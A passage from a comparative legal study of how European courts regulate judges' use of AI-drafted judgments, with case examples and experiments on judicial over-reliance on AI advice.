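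Article 15 sets no penalty for a judge who lets software decide. The losing party can appeal if the reasons are missing or merely apparent, and the judge may face disciplinary proceedings. The 2006 decree on magistrates' discipline makes it an offence to seriously breach the law through inexcusable ignorance or negligence, or to improperly entrust one's own tasks to "others". The first offence would be easier to prove, because it is unclear whether "others" includes a chatbot.

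A litigant might never find out that a judge had used AI, and so might not know there was anything to complain about. Article 13 of the same law requires lawyers and other professionals to tell their clients which AI systems they use, but Article 15 does not require judges to tell the parties.

### Spain allows a draft when the judge asks for one

Spanish law deals with AI drafts directly. Royal Decree-law 6/2023, a government decree with the force of statute, calls it an "assisted action" when a court's computer system generates all or part of a draft that may support a decision. Under Article 57, such a draft is not a judicial decision until the competent authority validates it. The same chapter permits fully automated actions only for simple steps that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering the pages of a file or recording that a judgment has become final. Deciding the €2,400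 claim would not qualify, because it requires interpreting the contract and the email.

Article 57 does not specify how carefully the judge must read a draft before validating it. The General Council of the Judiciary (Consejo General del Poder Judicial), which governs Spain's judges, addressed this in January 2026 in its *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*. Under the instruction, a judge who uses an AI draft must carry out a "personal, complete and critical" review and remains solely responsible for the decision.

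The instruction binds judges because the Consejo General del Poder Judicial issued it under Article 230 of the Organic Law of the Judiciary, which makes the council's instructions on judges' use of technology compulsory. In the preamble, the council cites the guidelines that CEPEJ had adopted less than two months earlier. The council made some of this European soft law, but not all of it, a duty for Spanish judges.

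According to the preamble, the council acted because several of the authorities that run Spain's courts are developing systems that draft judgments, some with help from the council's own documentation centre. The council has already set data protection and AI requirements for one such project in the commercial courts.

Article 230 also obliges courts to use the technical means that the authorities provide, so a ministry might have argued that judges must use its drafting system. But under point 7 of the instruction, the system may generate an AI draft only if the judge wants one, and she must be free to change all of it before validating it. The judge in the agency's case would therefore not find a draft judgment for €2,400 on her screen when she opened the file. Point 7 thus avoids the conflict in the CEPEJ guidelines between automatic activation and the judge's right to opt out.

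However, the judge can request the draft as soon as she opens the file, before reading any of the emails. The instruction protects her choice to have a draft or not, but does not require her to reach a view first. The protection then depends on what a "complete" review means. If she has to review only the draft, she can do so without discovering the missing discount. The better reading is that she must review the file too, because the council also forbids judges to delegate the assessment of facts and evidence, and she cannot assess an email if she does not know it exists.

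Point 8 bans the use of AI output that conditions a judge's independence or freedom of judgment "directly or indirectly". This extends the Spanish rule from output that binds in law to output that binds in practice. The ban is hard to apply because a judge who adopts a good legal argument from a draft has been influenced by it but has done nothing wrong, and a judge influenced in a harmful way may not notice. It makes most sense for arrangements that others can see, such as a court president's list of judges who reject drafts, but point 8 is addressed to judges, who rarely design these arrangements.

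The instruction also allows judges to use AI for internal outlines, summaries and working drafts, as long as these decide nothing and do not replace the judge's personal writing of the judgment. Point 7 sets stricter conditions for drafts of the judgment itself. In practice the two categories overlap, since a summary of the facts and the disputed issues could go into a judgment almost unchanged.

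Spanish judges may normally use only AI systems that the justice authorities or the Consejo General del Poder Judicial have provided, and the council audits the authorities' systems. They may use other tools for preparation or study if all the information comes from publicly accessible sources. A judge could have a public chatbot translate a French judgment on late delivery, but she could not paste in the agency's email. She probably could not get around this by changing the names and asking about an "imaginary" translation agency, because the council defines judicial data as any information from the case that she has access to through her work.

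The council also states that AI drafts are never automated decisions. Since the SCHUFA judgment on credit scores, that statement cannot settle the question under EU data protection law. It is true of a draft that a judge has seriously examined, but it is least reliable when judges sign drafts without reading them, which is when a litigant would most want to challenge it.

The preamble justifies requiring a human judge by describing what judges do. They establish the facts, select and interpret the law, and resolve the dispute, using the "intellective and volitional capacities" at the core of their function. The argument from intellect may weaken as models improve, but the argument from will doesn't depend on a model's accuracy. A court's judgment states what the publisher probably owes and also commands the publisher to pay. On this view, the command has to come from somebody who holds judicial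 power and intends to exercise it. The council does not develop the point, and a critic could reply that a legislature already turns its will into commands through automatic tax assessments.

A judge who breaks the instruction may be liable under the Organic Law, and Spain has already fined a judge who used a chatbot. But disciplining a judge does not change the judgment, so the publisher would still have to appeal. It might not know it had grounds, because the instruction does not require judges to tell the parties about AI. The council also left out CEPEJ's express rule that judges need not justify departing from AI output, although the instruction's ban on indirect influence arguably covers this.

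A government draft law of March 2025 would give the council further powers by making its data protection directorate responsible for enforcing the AI Act on high-risk systems in the courts. The council would audit the tools, police their suppliers and write the rules for the judges who use them. This is a lot of power for one body, but it would keep supervision of the tools away from the ministries that build and buy them.

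### England and Wales require judges to read the documents

England and Wales have no equivalent of Italy's Article 15. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary has issued two soft-law documents. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders*, updated in October 2025, addresses individual judges and their staff. The *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026 guides the senior judges who, with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice, decide which tools to adopt. A litigant who needs binding law can rely on Article 6 of the European Convention, which the Human Rights Act 1998 made enforceable in British courts.

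According to the position statement, AI is to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work, according to the statement as quoted in Rose (2026), *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*. This requirement therefore covers a summary that the judge reads but never copies, whereas CEPEJ's general duty of review applies to output that goes into a judicial act or decision.

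EIN's *Judiciary issues new guidance on the use of artificial intelligence* reproduces a sentence from the guidance that is more useful to the publisher: "Judges must always read the underlying documents". A judge who does so will find the email even if the draft or the summary omits it. This requirement is more definite than Spain's "complete" review, which could mean a complete review of the draft alone.

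The same sentence limits how much time AI can save. If the judge has to read all 300 pages of a file anyway, a summary can help her find her way around it but can't replace the reading. The judiciary has run pilots on summarising, transcribing, redacting, building chronologies and analysing documents, which also examined how much human checking the output needs. The amount of checking matters more than the speed of the software, because a chronology written in a minute saves no time if the judge needs an hour to check it. Rose does not list drafting judgments among the uses.

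It is unclear whether an English judge may have AI draft her reasons. The 2025 guidance recommends against using AI for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That assessment covers public chatbots as of autumn 2025 and is no reason to keep a better system from doing legal analysis. The 2026 statement that AI must not displace judicial reasoning applies however good the AI is. It would probably bar a judge from using a complete AI draft she received before forming a view, but would probably let her use software to improve the language of reasons she had already written.

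The English guidance and CEPEJ also disagree about disclosure. CEPEJ gives the parties a right to know which elements of a decision AI assisted with, but English judges are "not generally obliged" to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. The English position follows from treating AI as one research aid among others, since nobody expects a judge to list the textbooks she consulted. But the CEPEJ position is more convincing for a system that summarises the evidence, because such a system, unlike a textbook, selects which parts of the parties' evidence to include.

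The two English documents are hard to reconcile on which AI tools judges may use. The guidance tells judges to use work devices and not to enter private information into public chatbots, which implies that they may use a public chatbot for other things. The position statement allows only approved tools that keep data in the United Kingdom, protect it to business standards and have no web access. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary describes the documents as complementary, with no overlap, but they give different answers on whether a judge may ask a public chatbot a general question about contract law. It is safer to follow the position statement, which is later and stricter. Disabling web access helps protect case data, but it also prevents the tool from checking whether a judgment it cites exists, unless the court connects it to a legal database.

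In England, a steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI has to assess new tools and new uses before they can go ahead. In Italy, a ministry authorises them. The English arrangement is better for judicial independence, although the judiciary still depends on the government for money and equipment.

In June 2026 the Ministry of Justice proposed a pilot of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes. The assistants would analyse case material, carry out legal research and identify cases that are ready for trial, according to Scottish Legal News. The guidance calls AI a poor way to research anything the judge cannot verify independently, so the pilot will need much better tools than the chatbots the guidance describes. CEPEJ would confine AI to technical support in cases that may end in detention, and analysing the evidence against a defendant seems to go beyond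 that.

The guidance tells judges to report leaks of confidential information but sets no penalty for misuse. Serious misconduct could lead to a disciplinary complaint, but a litigant would mainly have to rely on an appeal. Crinion v IG Markets (2013) suggests that an appeal might fail. The judge in that case had taken most of his judgment almost word for word from the closing submissions of the winning side's barrister. The Court of Appeal criticised him strongly but upheld the judgment because it was satisfied that he had considered the other side's case. A judge who copied an AI draft might be treated the same way if the file showed that she had thought about the arguments herself.

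### Norway argues about who sets the premises

Norway's courts administration, Domstoladministrasjonen, runs the courts but cannot tell judges how to decide cases. It thinks AI can improve quality and efficiency, as long as its use stays within limits that protect the courts' independence and public trust. The body that nominates Norwegian judges had raised concerns about a shortage of applicants, and the administration thinks good digital tools can help recruitment by making it easier to offer the flexible working life that future staff expect.

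Norway's courts began to use AI in 2024. The Norwegian Courts Administration (Domstoladministrasjonen) introduced Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general AI assistant, through a project that included a risk analysis, a pilot and training, according to its report *Innføring av Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat i Norges domstoler*. Another version of the report, *Sluttrapport* (2025), opens with a summary written by Copilot and labelled as such.

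In 2026 the administration circulated draft guidance on using AI in judicial work. According to *Norska advokatsamfundet om AI* (Gräsberg, 2026), the draft would allow AI to summarise the facts, correct and improve language, check texts for consistency and create templates for current cases from earlier ones. This list is modest compared with the Spanish instruction, which allows drafts of whole judgments.

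The Norwegian Bar Association nevertheless considers parts of the guidance dangerous. In its reply, it argues that judges should not use AI to assess evidence, apply the law or give reasons. It warns that a well-written and seemingly balanced AI draft "can set the premises for the further analysis", even if the judge meant to use AI only as a tool. The association would perhaps accept AI for language, structure and proofreading, but only after the judge has written the text and finished its legal content. It also wants the guidance to specify compulsory checks and to require that others can trace how a court used AI.

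In the agency's case, a draft might begin by stating that the parties agree on the price and disagree only about whether the third translation arrived late. The judge could correct every sentence and still decide the wrong question, because the dispute is really about what the agency promised in its email. A draft sets premises by choosing the issue, and better prose makes this effect stronger. The objection does not depend on AI making obvious mistakes. If the draft always identified the right issue, the publisher would lose nothing in accuracy, but the judge would still be working within a framework she had not chosen.

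The administration can reasonably answer that a judge never starts from nothing, since each side's lawyers tell her what the case is about, and that courts used templates long before generative AI. Writing factual summaries also takes up a lot of a judge's time, and she can correct an AI summary if she knows the file. But she knows that each lawyer represents a client, and the other side will point out what that lawyer omits. An AI summary appears neutral, and if the parties never see it, they can't correct it.

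Ineos Tyssedal, which runs a smelting works in western Norway, had been disputing its property tax valuation with Ullensvang municipality since 2020. In August 2026, while the guidance was still a draft, the district court dismissed part of the company's latest claim at the municipality's request. Ineos appealed, and complained that the court had attributed arguments to it that it had never made and that AI had probably written them. The municipality agreed that the court had misstated both sides' arguments, but said that this had not affected the result.

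The Gulating Court of Appeal quashed the order, as Rett24's *Kjennelse opphevet etter KI-mistanke* (2026) reports. It counted nine paragraphs of arguments that Ineos had not made. Ineos's only argument was that the law cannot require a complaint about something nobody can complain about, and this appeared in neither the order's summary nor its assessment. The court of appeal held that the reasons were inadequate whatever the cause, and made no finding on whether AI had written them.

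Rett24 ran the order through Pangram, a commercial program for detecting AI text. Pangram classified the summary of the parties' arguments as entirely AI-generated and the court's own assessment as entirely human. A detector's result is not proof, even with a reported accuracy of 97.5%. If the result is right, the judge used AI to summarise the arguments and assessed them without it, which sounds like a safe division of work. But the assessment did not address the argument that the summary had left out. This is what one would expect if the bar association's objection is right, although one order cannot show that the judge would have noticed the argument without AI.

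The case also shows that a litigant can win without proving that the court used AI. Norway's Dispute Act requires adequate reasons, and Ineos only had to compare the order with its own written submissions. The publisher would find it harder to win if a draft described its arguments correctly but overlooked an email on page 140, because a missing document is hard to detect from a fluent judgment. Ordinary appeals are therefore better at correcting invented content than at correcting a selection of facts that influenced the judge.

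### Reasoning before or after the draft

Italy's statute is compatible with the judge reasoning either before or after seeing AI output. Spain lets the judge see an AI draft first. England's ban on AI displacing the judge's reasoning suggests that she should reason first, but it doesn't specify an order. The Norwegian Bar Association wants the judge to reason first, as CEPEJ's advisory board did.

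The argument for letting a judge read an AI draft before she reasons through the case herself is strongest in mass claims. If 500 passengers sue an airline over the same cancelled flight, the judge has already reasoned about the common questions by the tenth case, and starting again each time would mostly add delay. An early draft may also mention an argument she would have missed. Judges in many countries already work from drafts by assistants, and few people think this alone means the assistant decides the case.

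The comparison with assistants is limited. A judge can ask her assistant why a draft does not mention the discount, and the assistant may remember having doubts about it. A program's explanation is less reliable. Assistants also differ from one another, so one person's repeated mistake affects a few cases, but the same system could repeat a mistake in every court that uses it.

A judge can get most of the benefits of an early draft by using software after she has reached a view. The software can compare her reasons with the file and list arguments she has not answered, which would have been useful in the Ineos case. She would lose the time that a complete first draft saves. Her gain in independence would depend on how strongly a first proposal influences people who are free to reject it, which experiments would have to measure.

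The order of work is also hard to enforce, because nobody can see when a judge made up her mind. A rule that she must "reason first" could become a formality. The advisory board's template is more practical, since the system would not write anything until she had filled it in. Spain could add such a step fairly easily, because its systems already have to wait for the judge to request a draft. The extra minutes seem worthwhile in a contested claim like the agency's, where one email changes the result, but they may not be in the five-hundredth airline case.

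| Question | Italy | Spain | England and Wales | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What force do the rules have? | Statute, plus soft law from the judges' council | Statute, plus an instruction that binds judges | Soft law | Draft soft law |
| May AI draft the reasons? | The statute does not say | Yes, if the judge asks for a draft and reviews it fully | Unclear; probably not before she has reasoned | Not among the uses reported from the draft; the bar association opposes it |
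| Which tools may judges use? | Those the ministry authorises | Those the authorities or the council provide; others only with public sources | Approved tools without web access | The administration has introduced Copilot Chat |
| Must judges tell the parties? | Article 15 contains no such duty | The instruction contains no such duty | Generally not | The bar association wants clear transparency rules |
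| What can follow a breach? | Appeal, possibly discipline | Discipline; appeal under ordinary law | Appeal; the guidance names no penalty | Appeal, if the reasons are inadequate |

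## Three judges who used a chatbot

Spain's judicial council has fined a judge who used ChatGPT to draft a judgment and left his questions in the text. A Dutch judge who used AI to find facts and an English judge who used it to summarise what the parties had written both disclosed this in published decisions. In all three cases, an outsider would struggle to tell how far the judge had relied on the output.

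### A draft with the questions left in

The Spanish judge sat in a provincial court, where several judges normally decide a case together and one drafts the judgment. According to The Portugal Post's *European Courts Draw Hard Line* (2026), which relies on the Spanish newspaper El Español, he gave the case files to ChatGPT, had it draft the judgment and presented the text to his colleagues as his own legal analysis. He forgot to delete his questions and the chatbot's replies before filing the text with the court registry. Press reports do not name the person who noticed them.

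Three authorities then reached different conclusions from the same facts. Ricardo Gonzalo Conde, the official who brings disciplinary charges against judges, argued that the judge had evaded his judicial function and presented a judgment that only appeared to be reasoned, according to apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026). He proposed a 15-day suspension and a fine of €501. The public prosecutor's office saw no offence and asked the council to close the case.

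The council's disciplinary commission took a position between the two and, by a majority, fined the judge €1,000 for revealing, outside the proper channels, information he had learned through his work. Article 418.8 of the Organic Law of the Judiciary, which does not mention AI, makes this a serious offence. The commission rejected the suspension because the judge had used ChatGPT "as aid and complement" and had not let it replace him.

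Reports conflict on when the commission ruled. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, keeps a public list of AI incidents. Its entry *Spanish Judge Fined for Using ChatGPT to Draft Judicial Sentence*, dated 27 April 2026, already reports the fine. At about the same time, the radio station Zol FM reported the majority vote and the rejected suspension. On 16 May, however, apd.cat wrote that the commission had yet to decide. It was probably repeating an older story, so the commission must have ruled by 27 April.

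The vote was by majority, so at least one member disagreed, but the press accounts do not report whether the minority wanted a suspension or no penalty, whether anyone appealed, or what happened to the judgment. That last question matters most to the parties. El Derecho's *Uso indebido de la IA en resoluciones judiciales y actos procesales*, a forum of legal experts published in autumn 2026, notes that Spanish law has no express procedural rule on whether improper use of AI invalidates a judgment. One contributor, Rafael Villafáñez Gallego, observes that the authorities have so far responded mainly with sanctions.

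### Estimates about solar panels

In the Netherlands, a homeowner sued his neighbours, claiming that their roof extension had made his solar panels 77% less profitable. In a judgment of 7 June 2024, a judge of the Gelderland district court estimated the damage "partly with the help of ChatGPT". In *Generatieve AI en de civiele rechter*, the Amsterdam legal scholars van Duin and Rietveld (2025) identify three points on which the judge used the chatbot, all of them part of fact-finding: the average life of solar panels, the average price of electricity, and whether damaged insulation could be reused. The judge put the life of the panels at 27.5 years, the middle of a range of 25 to 30, according to DutchReview's *A Dutch judge used ChatGPT to help reach a verdict*.

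The court published the judgment on 26 July, and the technology site Tweakers first reported it, according to Advocatie. A court spokesman responded that ChatGPT had been only one of several sources and its answers had not determined the result, according to Dutch News' *Dutch judge uses ChatGPT to help reach a verdict* (2024). The reports mention no sanction.

The spokesman's answer is easier to test than most such statements because the chatbot supplied numbers. Suppose the panels were ten years old and the shade cost their owner €100 a year. If the panels lasted 27.5 years in total, he would lose €1,750 over the remaining 17.5 years. He would lose €1,500 if they lasted 25 years and €2,000 if they lasted 30. Using either end of the range instead of the midpoint would therefore change the award by about 14%. Anyone with the judgment and a better figure could redo the calculation and see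 how much the chatbot's answer mattered, which nobody can do with a summary of the evidence or a paragraph of legal reasoning.

A bigger problem was that the parties had no chance to comment on the chatbot's answers. Article 6 of the European Convention entitles them to know and discuss the material on which a court bases its decision, including material the court found for itself. In Krčmář and Others v. the Czech Republic (2000), the Strasbourg court found a violation because the Czech Constitutional Court had collected documents on its own initiative and relied on them without showing them to the applicants. Dutch law makes an exception for facts of common knowledge, but the life of a solar panel isn't one of them, as van Duin and Rietveld also conclude. The homeowner should have been able to argue that his type of panel lasts longer, and the neighbours should have been able to argue that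 the electricity price was too high.

Some Dutch commentators thought the judge's method would have been acceptable if the parties had been able to discuss the answers. They compared it to looking something up on Google. Van Duin and Rietveld disagree, because a web search leads to a source that the parties can examine, while ChatGPT at the time could not search the internet and gave only an answer. The judgment did not specify the version of ChatGPT, the question asked or any other source used to check the answer, so the parties would have been commenting on a figure with no traceable basis. Dutch judges have wide discretion to estimate damages, but the two scholars think this discretion is for inherently uncertain matters and does not replace fact-finding.

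This criticism of the 2024 judgment is convincing. But the two scholars also consider chatbots unsuitable for judicial fact-finding in principle, even if they display sources, because the answer is still a statistical prediction. That seems too strict for a judge who uses a chatbot only to find a source. If it leads her to a manufacturer's data sheet, she can read the sheet, send it to both parties and cite it in the judgment. The neighbours could then challenge it like any other document, and it would not matter how the judge had found it.

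### An English judge who explained himself

Christopher McNall, a judge in the tax chamber of the First-tier Tribunal, disclosed his use of AI in a decision of 22 August 2025. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* reports that this was apparently the first time a UK judge had done so in a published ruling. The dispute in *VP Evans (as executrix of HB Evans, deceased) & Ors* (2025) involved eleven appeals about capital gains tax on offshore trusts, with about £15 million at stake. At this stage, McNall was deciding only whether the tax authority, HMRC, had to give the taxpayers five categories of documents, and he granted part of their request.

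He explained that he had used AI "principally" to summarise the documents. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did not use AI for legal research. The judiciary's guidance at the time provided for Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which keeps data private as long as judges are logged into their official accounts. He therefore did not face the Spanish judge's problem with confidentiality. He noted that judges do not generally have to describe their preparatory work, but thought it appropriate to do so here.

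McNall considered the application well suited to AI because it was a separate procedural question he could decide on paper. He had heard no witnesses and did not have to judge anybody's honesty. CEPEJ also prefers documentary cases for its pilots, but it has small and simple claims in mind. McNall looked at the kind of decision rather than the amount of money, which makes sense for a summarising tool because a large tax bill does not make five written submissions harder to check.

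He wrote "I am the decision-maker" and said that the evaluation, the weighing of arguments and the terms of the order had been entirely his. Parts of the decision fit this account. He doubted HMRC's search partly because the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were missing from its list. He rejected both sides' positions on correspondence and worked out a compromise. He also ordered HMRC to hand over documents that harmed its own case, and acknowledged that this departed from the usual rule.

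But a current language model could also write these passages, so they are weak evidence of who did the thinking. The word "principally" does not rule out other uses, and McNall did not publish his questions or the summaries. The taxpayers could compare his account of their arguments with what they had submitted, as Ineos did in Norway, but they had to take his word for the rest. There is no particular reason to doubt it, since he volunteered the information, but a judge who had relied on AI much more heavily could have written the same eight paragraphs.

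### Proving that a judge did not decide

The Spanish commission could establish the breach of confidentiality from the upload of the case papers alone. To show that the judge had not decided the case, it would have needed to know what he read, when he formed a view and how closely he examined the draft. The questions to ChatGPT that he left behind might have helped. If he had asked it to write a judgment dismissing the claim because a deadline had passed, he would at least have chosen the result and the main reason himself. If he had asked who should win, the commission would have had much better grounds for the suspension. The press accounts do not reproduce the questions, so outsiders cannot assess the commission's finding that ChatGPT merely supported him.

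The fine also depended on which tool he used. With an authorised court system, he could have uploaded the same papers, asked the same questions and signed the same draft without disclosing anything to an outside company. As judges switch to the systems that Spanish authorities are developing, confidentiality rules will become less useful for punishing judges who let software decide, and signing a draft will become easier.

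Under English law, a fair reading of the decision must make clear that the judge applied "their own independent judgment". McNall quoted this test from Medpro Healthcare v HMRC, a 2025 Upper Tribunal decision. The test worked reasonably well when good reasons were hard to write without thinking about the case, but now that AI can write them, they are weaker evidence of the judge's own work.

The judge's own testimony also has limits, even if it is honest. *Boletín Inteligencia Artificial*, the bulletin of a Spanish judges' association, warns in its introduction to the articles by Montalbán Losada, Piñeiro Vilas and Serrano (2026) that assistance can turn into delegation without anyone noticing. Piñeiro Vilas proposes adding "cognitive independence" to the traditional idea of judicial independence, by which she means a judge's real ability to form a view of her own. A judge who has lost some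 of that ability may sincerely believe that she decided the case, so asking her would not settle whether she did.

Litigants have a better chance of showing that a judge relied on AI when it leaves visible errors. The OECD's *Portuguese Judge Disciplined for Using AI to Draft Court Ruling* (2025) reports that defence lawyers complained about a Lisbon Court of Appeal ruling that cited invented laws and case law, and that Portugal's judicial council opened disciplinary proceedings over the judges' alleged use of ChatGPT. An invented statute is strong evidence that nobody checked the text, but it does not prove that the software chose the outcome, because a judge may decide first and then ask for supporting citations. As systems invent fewer sources, litigants will lose this clue, although judges may rely on the output just as much.

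Two Colombian cases show how evidence of timing can help. In the earlier one, a judge in Cartagena ruled on a child's medical costs and printed his questions to ChatGPT, with the answers, in the judgment. Colombia's Constitutional Court found no breach of due process. Ámbito Jurídico's *ABC Sentencia IA T-323/24* (2024) explains the court's reasoning that the judge had identified his thesis, the applicable law and the relevant precedent, and had resolved the case, before he turned to the chatbot. Printing the exchange allowed others to review his use of AI. But a judge can write the opening of a judgment last, so a paragraph's position is only modest evidence of when the judge did the work.

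In the later case, the defence in a criminal trial in Cali found a document in the digital case file that assessed the evidence and convicted the defendant. It bore the judge's signature, according to the defendant's complaint in *STP21973-2025* (2025). El Cronista's *Corte Suprema pone freno a una escandalosa sentencia hecha con inteligencia artificial* appears to describe the same case. The document imposed 18 years in prison before the closing arguments, and showed signs of AI. Colombia's Supreme Court concluded that its existence compromised the judge's impartiality. The timing mattered more than the signs of AI, because a conviction handwritten by the judge before the closing arguments would have been just as damaging.

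### A record of who decided

To prove that AI output decided the case in practice, a litigant has to show that the output came before the judge's own view, that it contained the result, and that the judge adopted it without a real examination. For the first two points, the court would have to keep timestamped records of the questions, the complete output and the version of the system. For the third, it would also need each draft of the judgment and a log of which documents the judge opened. Van Duin and Rietveld recommend that judges record how they used AI and how they verified the results. That would help, but a judge's later description of her checks is weaker evidence than a log the system made at the time.

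In the €2,400 claim, where the email about the €500 discount is easy to miss, such a log might contain one of these sequences.

| What the log contains | What a reviewing court could infer |
|---|---|
| 9:02, the system drafts a judgment for €2,400; 9:04, the judge signs it; she never opens the emails | Very probably, the draft decided the case |
| 9:02, the system drafts a judgment for €2,400; 9:10, she opens the emails; 9:50, she signs the draft unchanged | Little: she may have considered the discount and rejected it, or overlooked it |
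| 9:02, she opens the emails; 9:30, she enters €1,900 and her reason; 9:31, the system writes the text | She decided first, unless she had consulted another tool |

The middle sequence will probably be the most common in courts where judges take their work seriously, and it is the hardest to interpret. A log can't show whether the judge understood a document that was open on her screen. Even the first sequence could be misread, because she might have read the emails on paper the day before.

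A court president could use logs to put pressure on judges, as with the records an oversight body would need, and in many European countries judges' deliberations are secret. If every losing party could obtain the log, judges would also have to justify each departure from a draft. A reasonable compromise would be to seal the log and let only the reviewing court open it, once a party has pointed to a concrete sign of trouble, such as a leftover question, an argument that nobody made or an ignored document. The CCJE was preparing an opinion on AI in judicial decisions in autumn 2026, El Derecho reports, and could propose such rules.

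The Spanish judge used ChatGPT through a commercial service, so no court log would have recorded the exchange. If he had deleted his questions, perhaps nobody would have known. Rules that limit judges to authorised tools therefore preserve evidence of AI use as well as protecting confidential data, but only when judges follow them.

The third sequence in the table suggests an easier way to prove a breach. If the law made the template proposed by CEPEJ's advisory board compulsory, a litigant could show that the judge's entry was missing or came after the draft, and would no longer have to prove what she was thinking. But a judge could still type "claim well founded" and leave the rest to the software. In the agency's case, a reviewing court would see that she had written nothing about the discount, but in a claim over an undisputed invoice there may be little else to write.

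## Experiments on whether advice that does not bind still steers judges

A log showing that a judge signed an AI draft within two minutes can't show how she would have decided without it. Researchers can estimate this for a group by giving advice to some people and not to others, or by deliberately giving wrong advice, and comparing the decisions. Few such experiments involve practising judges, and none of those below measured how many judges would sign a deliberately wrong draft judgment. The best available evidence comes from studies of judges with a chatbot, law students checking debt claims, lay people judging invented crimes and American judges with risk scores.

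### A chatbot for Pakistani judges

The largest of these trials took place in Pakistan's trial courts. In *Courts of Tomorrow* (2026), Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash describe JudgeGPT, an assistant they built on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, which searches Pakistani judgments and statutes before it answers. They randomly divided 1,559 judges into three groups. The first group of 1,197 received the assistant and training in how to use it, the second group of 180 received the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and the third group of 182 took only the general course.

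Judges were free to ignore the tool, and many who took only the general course largely did. Judges in that group logged in about 10 times and sent 25 prompts on average, compared with 56 logins and 212 prompts for judges with the specific training.

Nearly 60% of the prompts asked for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had apparently already reached a conclusion and wanted the tool to write or edit the text. In another fifth, the judge asked the tool to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input. CEPEJ's guidelines are meant to prevent this last use. The prompts show only what judges asked for, though, and the judges may have rejected the answers.

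The researchers estimate that courts where about 20% of the judges had the tool and the specific training resolved 6.3% more cases than they would have without them. The rate of appeals did not rise. This is good evidence on speed but weak evidence on accuracy, because a litigant who doesn't know that the judge overlooked a document has less reason to appeal, and any appeals filed will take years to produce reversals. The estimate also rests on a comparison between districts about nine months after the first training course.

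The researchers also had a language model compare opinions that the same judge wrote before and after the experiment began. The model chose the later opinion in 59% of the pairs from judges who had the tool and specific training, against 42% in the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the model's choices about 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other. Because the model compared the opinions without the case files, it could choose an opinion for its clear reasoning about a €2,400 debt even if that opinion left out the email about the discount.

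### Law students and debtors who did not answer

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on a task close to the payment claims in CEPEJ's list of pilots. When a debtor in California does not respond to a claim, the company that bought the debt can ask for a default judgment. Court staff must first check about a dozen requirements, sometimes in as little as four minutes. The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that marks seven of these requirements as satisfied or not and links each recommendation to passages in the file.

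Researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes per case. Those with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and took 26% less time per requirement, but the benefit varied with the task.

| What the student had to check | Errors, students alone | Errors, assistant alone | Errors, students with assistant |
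|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the last payment, and whether the claim was in time | 22% | 14% | 12% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Whether the request for judgment went beyond the original claim | 10% | 7% | 10% |

On the date of the last payment, students and assistant together did better than either alone, so the students must have corrected some of its mistakes. On the last task they did worse than the assistant alone, which means they rejected some correct recommendations. Debtors still gained from the assistant, even though the 10% figure did not change. Students with the assistant detected 18 of the 19 excessive requests, compared with 11 for those without it, but they also raised more false alarms.

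Two other results may reflect over-reliance on the assistant, though the difference could easily be chance. For the written-off balance and the debtor's address, students with the assistant caught 29 of 41 defects, compared with 32 for students working alone.

The students were new to this work and used the tool for one session of about four hours. A clerk who has worked with a usually reliable tool for months might check its output less. The court also missed defects without AI. In a random sample of 100 requests, it had rejected none on these requirements, although the researchers found six with defects that should have prevented judgment altogether.

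Other trials with law students measured whether AI improves legal work. They provide little evidence about deference, because a grade for the finished work doesn't show how many wrong suggestions a student accepted. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their analysis only slightly and inconsistently. *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that newer tools, including OpenAI's o1-preview, improved quality as well as speed.

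### When the advice is wrong

To measure the effect of wrong advice, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, and the easiest way is to make it wrong themselves. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) did this in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. They asked 150 lay people in Spain to read testimony in three criminal cases and rate the probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A fictitious AI system gave its own rating, which was correct in the first two cases and contradicted the testimony in the third. Half the participants saw the AI's rating before giving their own, and half saw it afterwards.

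In the third case, 66% of those who had not yet seen the wrong advice gave the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had. When participants had to confirm or change the AI's rating, only 25 of the 150 (17%) confirmed it, but another 67 chose "medium", which was also wrong. A court that monitored only how often judges accepted the software's proposal would have concluded that the advice had little influence.

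In a second experiment, 260 Spanish speakers from several countries rated guilt in nine cases on a scale from 0 to 100. Wrong advice raised the average rating from 18 to 28 when the testimony pointed to innocence, and lowered it from 80 to 71 when the testimony pointed to guilt. The averages stayed on the correct side of the midpoint. A shift of about ten points would rarely change the verdict in a clear case, but it might in a close one.

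Professional experience helps people resist wrong AI advice, though perhaps not enough. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), an experiment on tutoring decisions, tutors who saw a wrong AI label answered wrongly 66% of the time, and lay people 76%. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway, but participants who saw no AI suggestions made significantly fewer errors on the same questions.

Older evidence suggests that lawyers are also open to suggestion. In an experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), 52 German legal professionals read about a shoplifter and threw dice to determine the prosecutor's demand. The researchers had loaded the dice to show a total of three or nine. Participants who threw three proposed an average sentence of about five months, and those who threw nine proposed about eight. Psychologists call this effect anchoring, in which a first number pulls later estimates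 towards it even if people know it is arbitrary. The sample was small, but *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), lists several other experiments and field studies that found anchoring in court.

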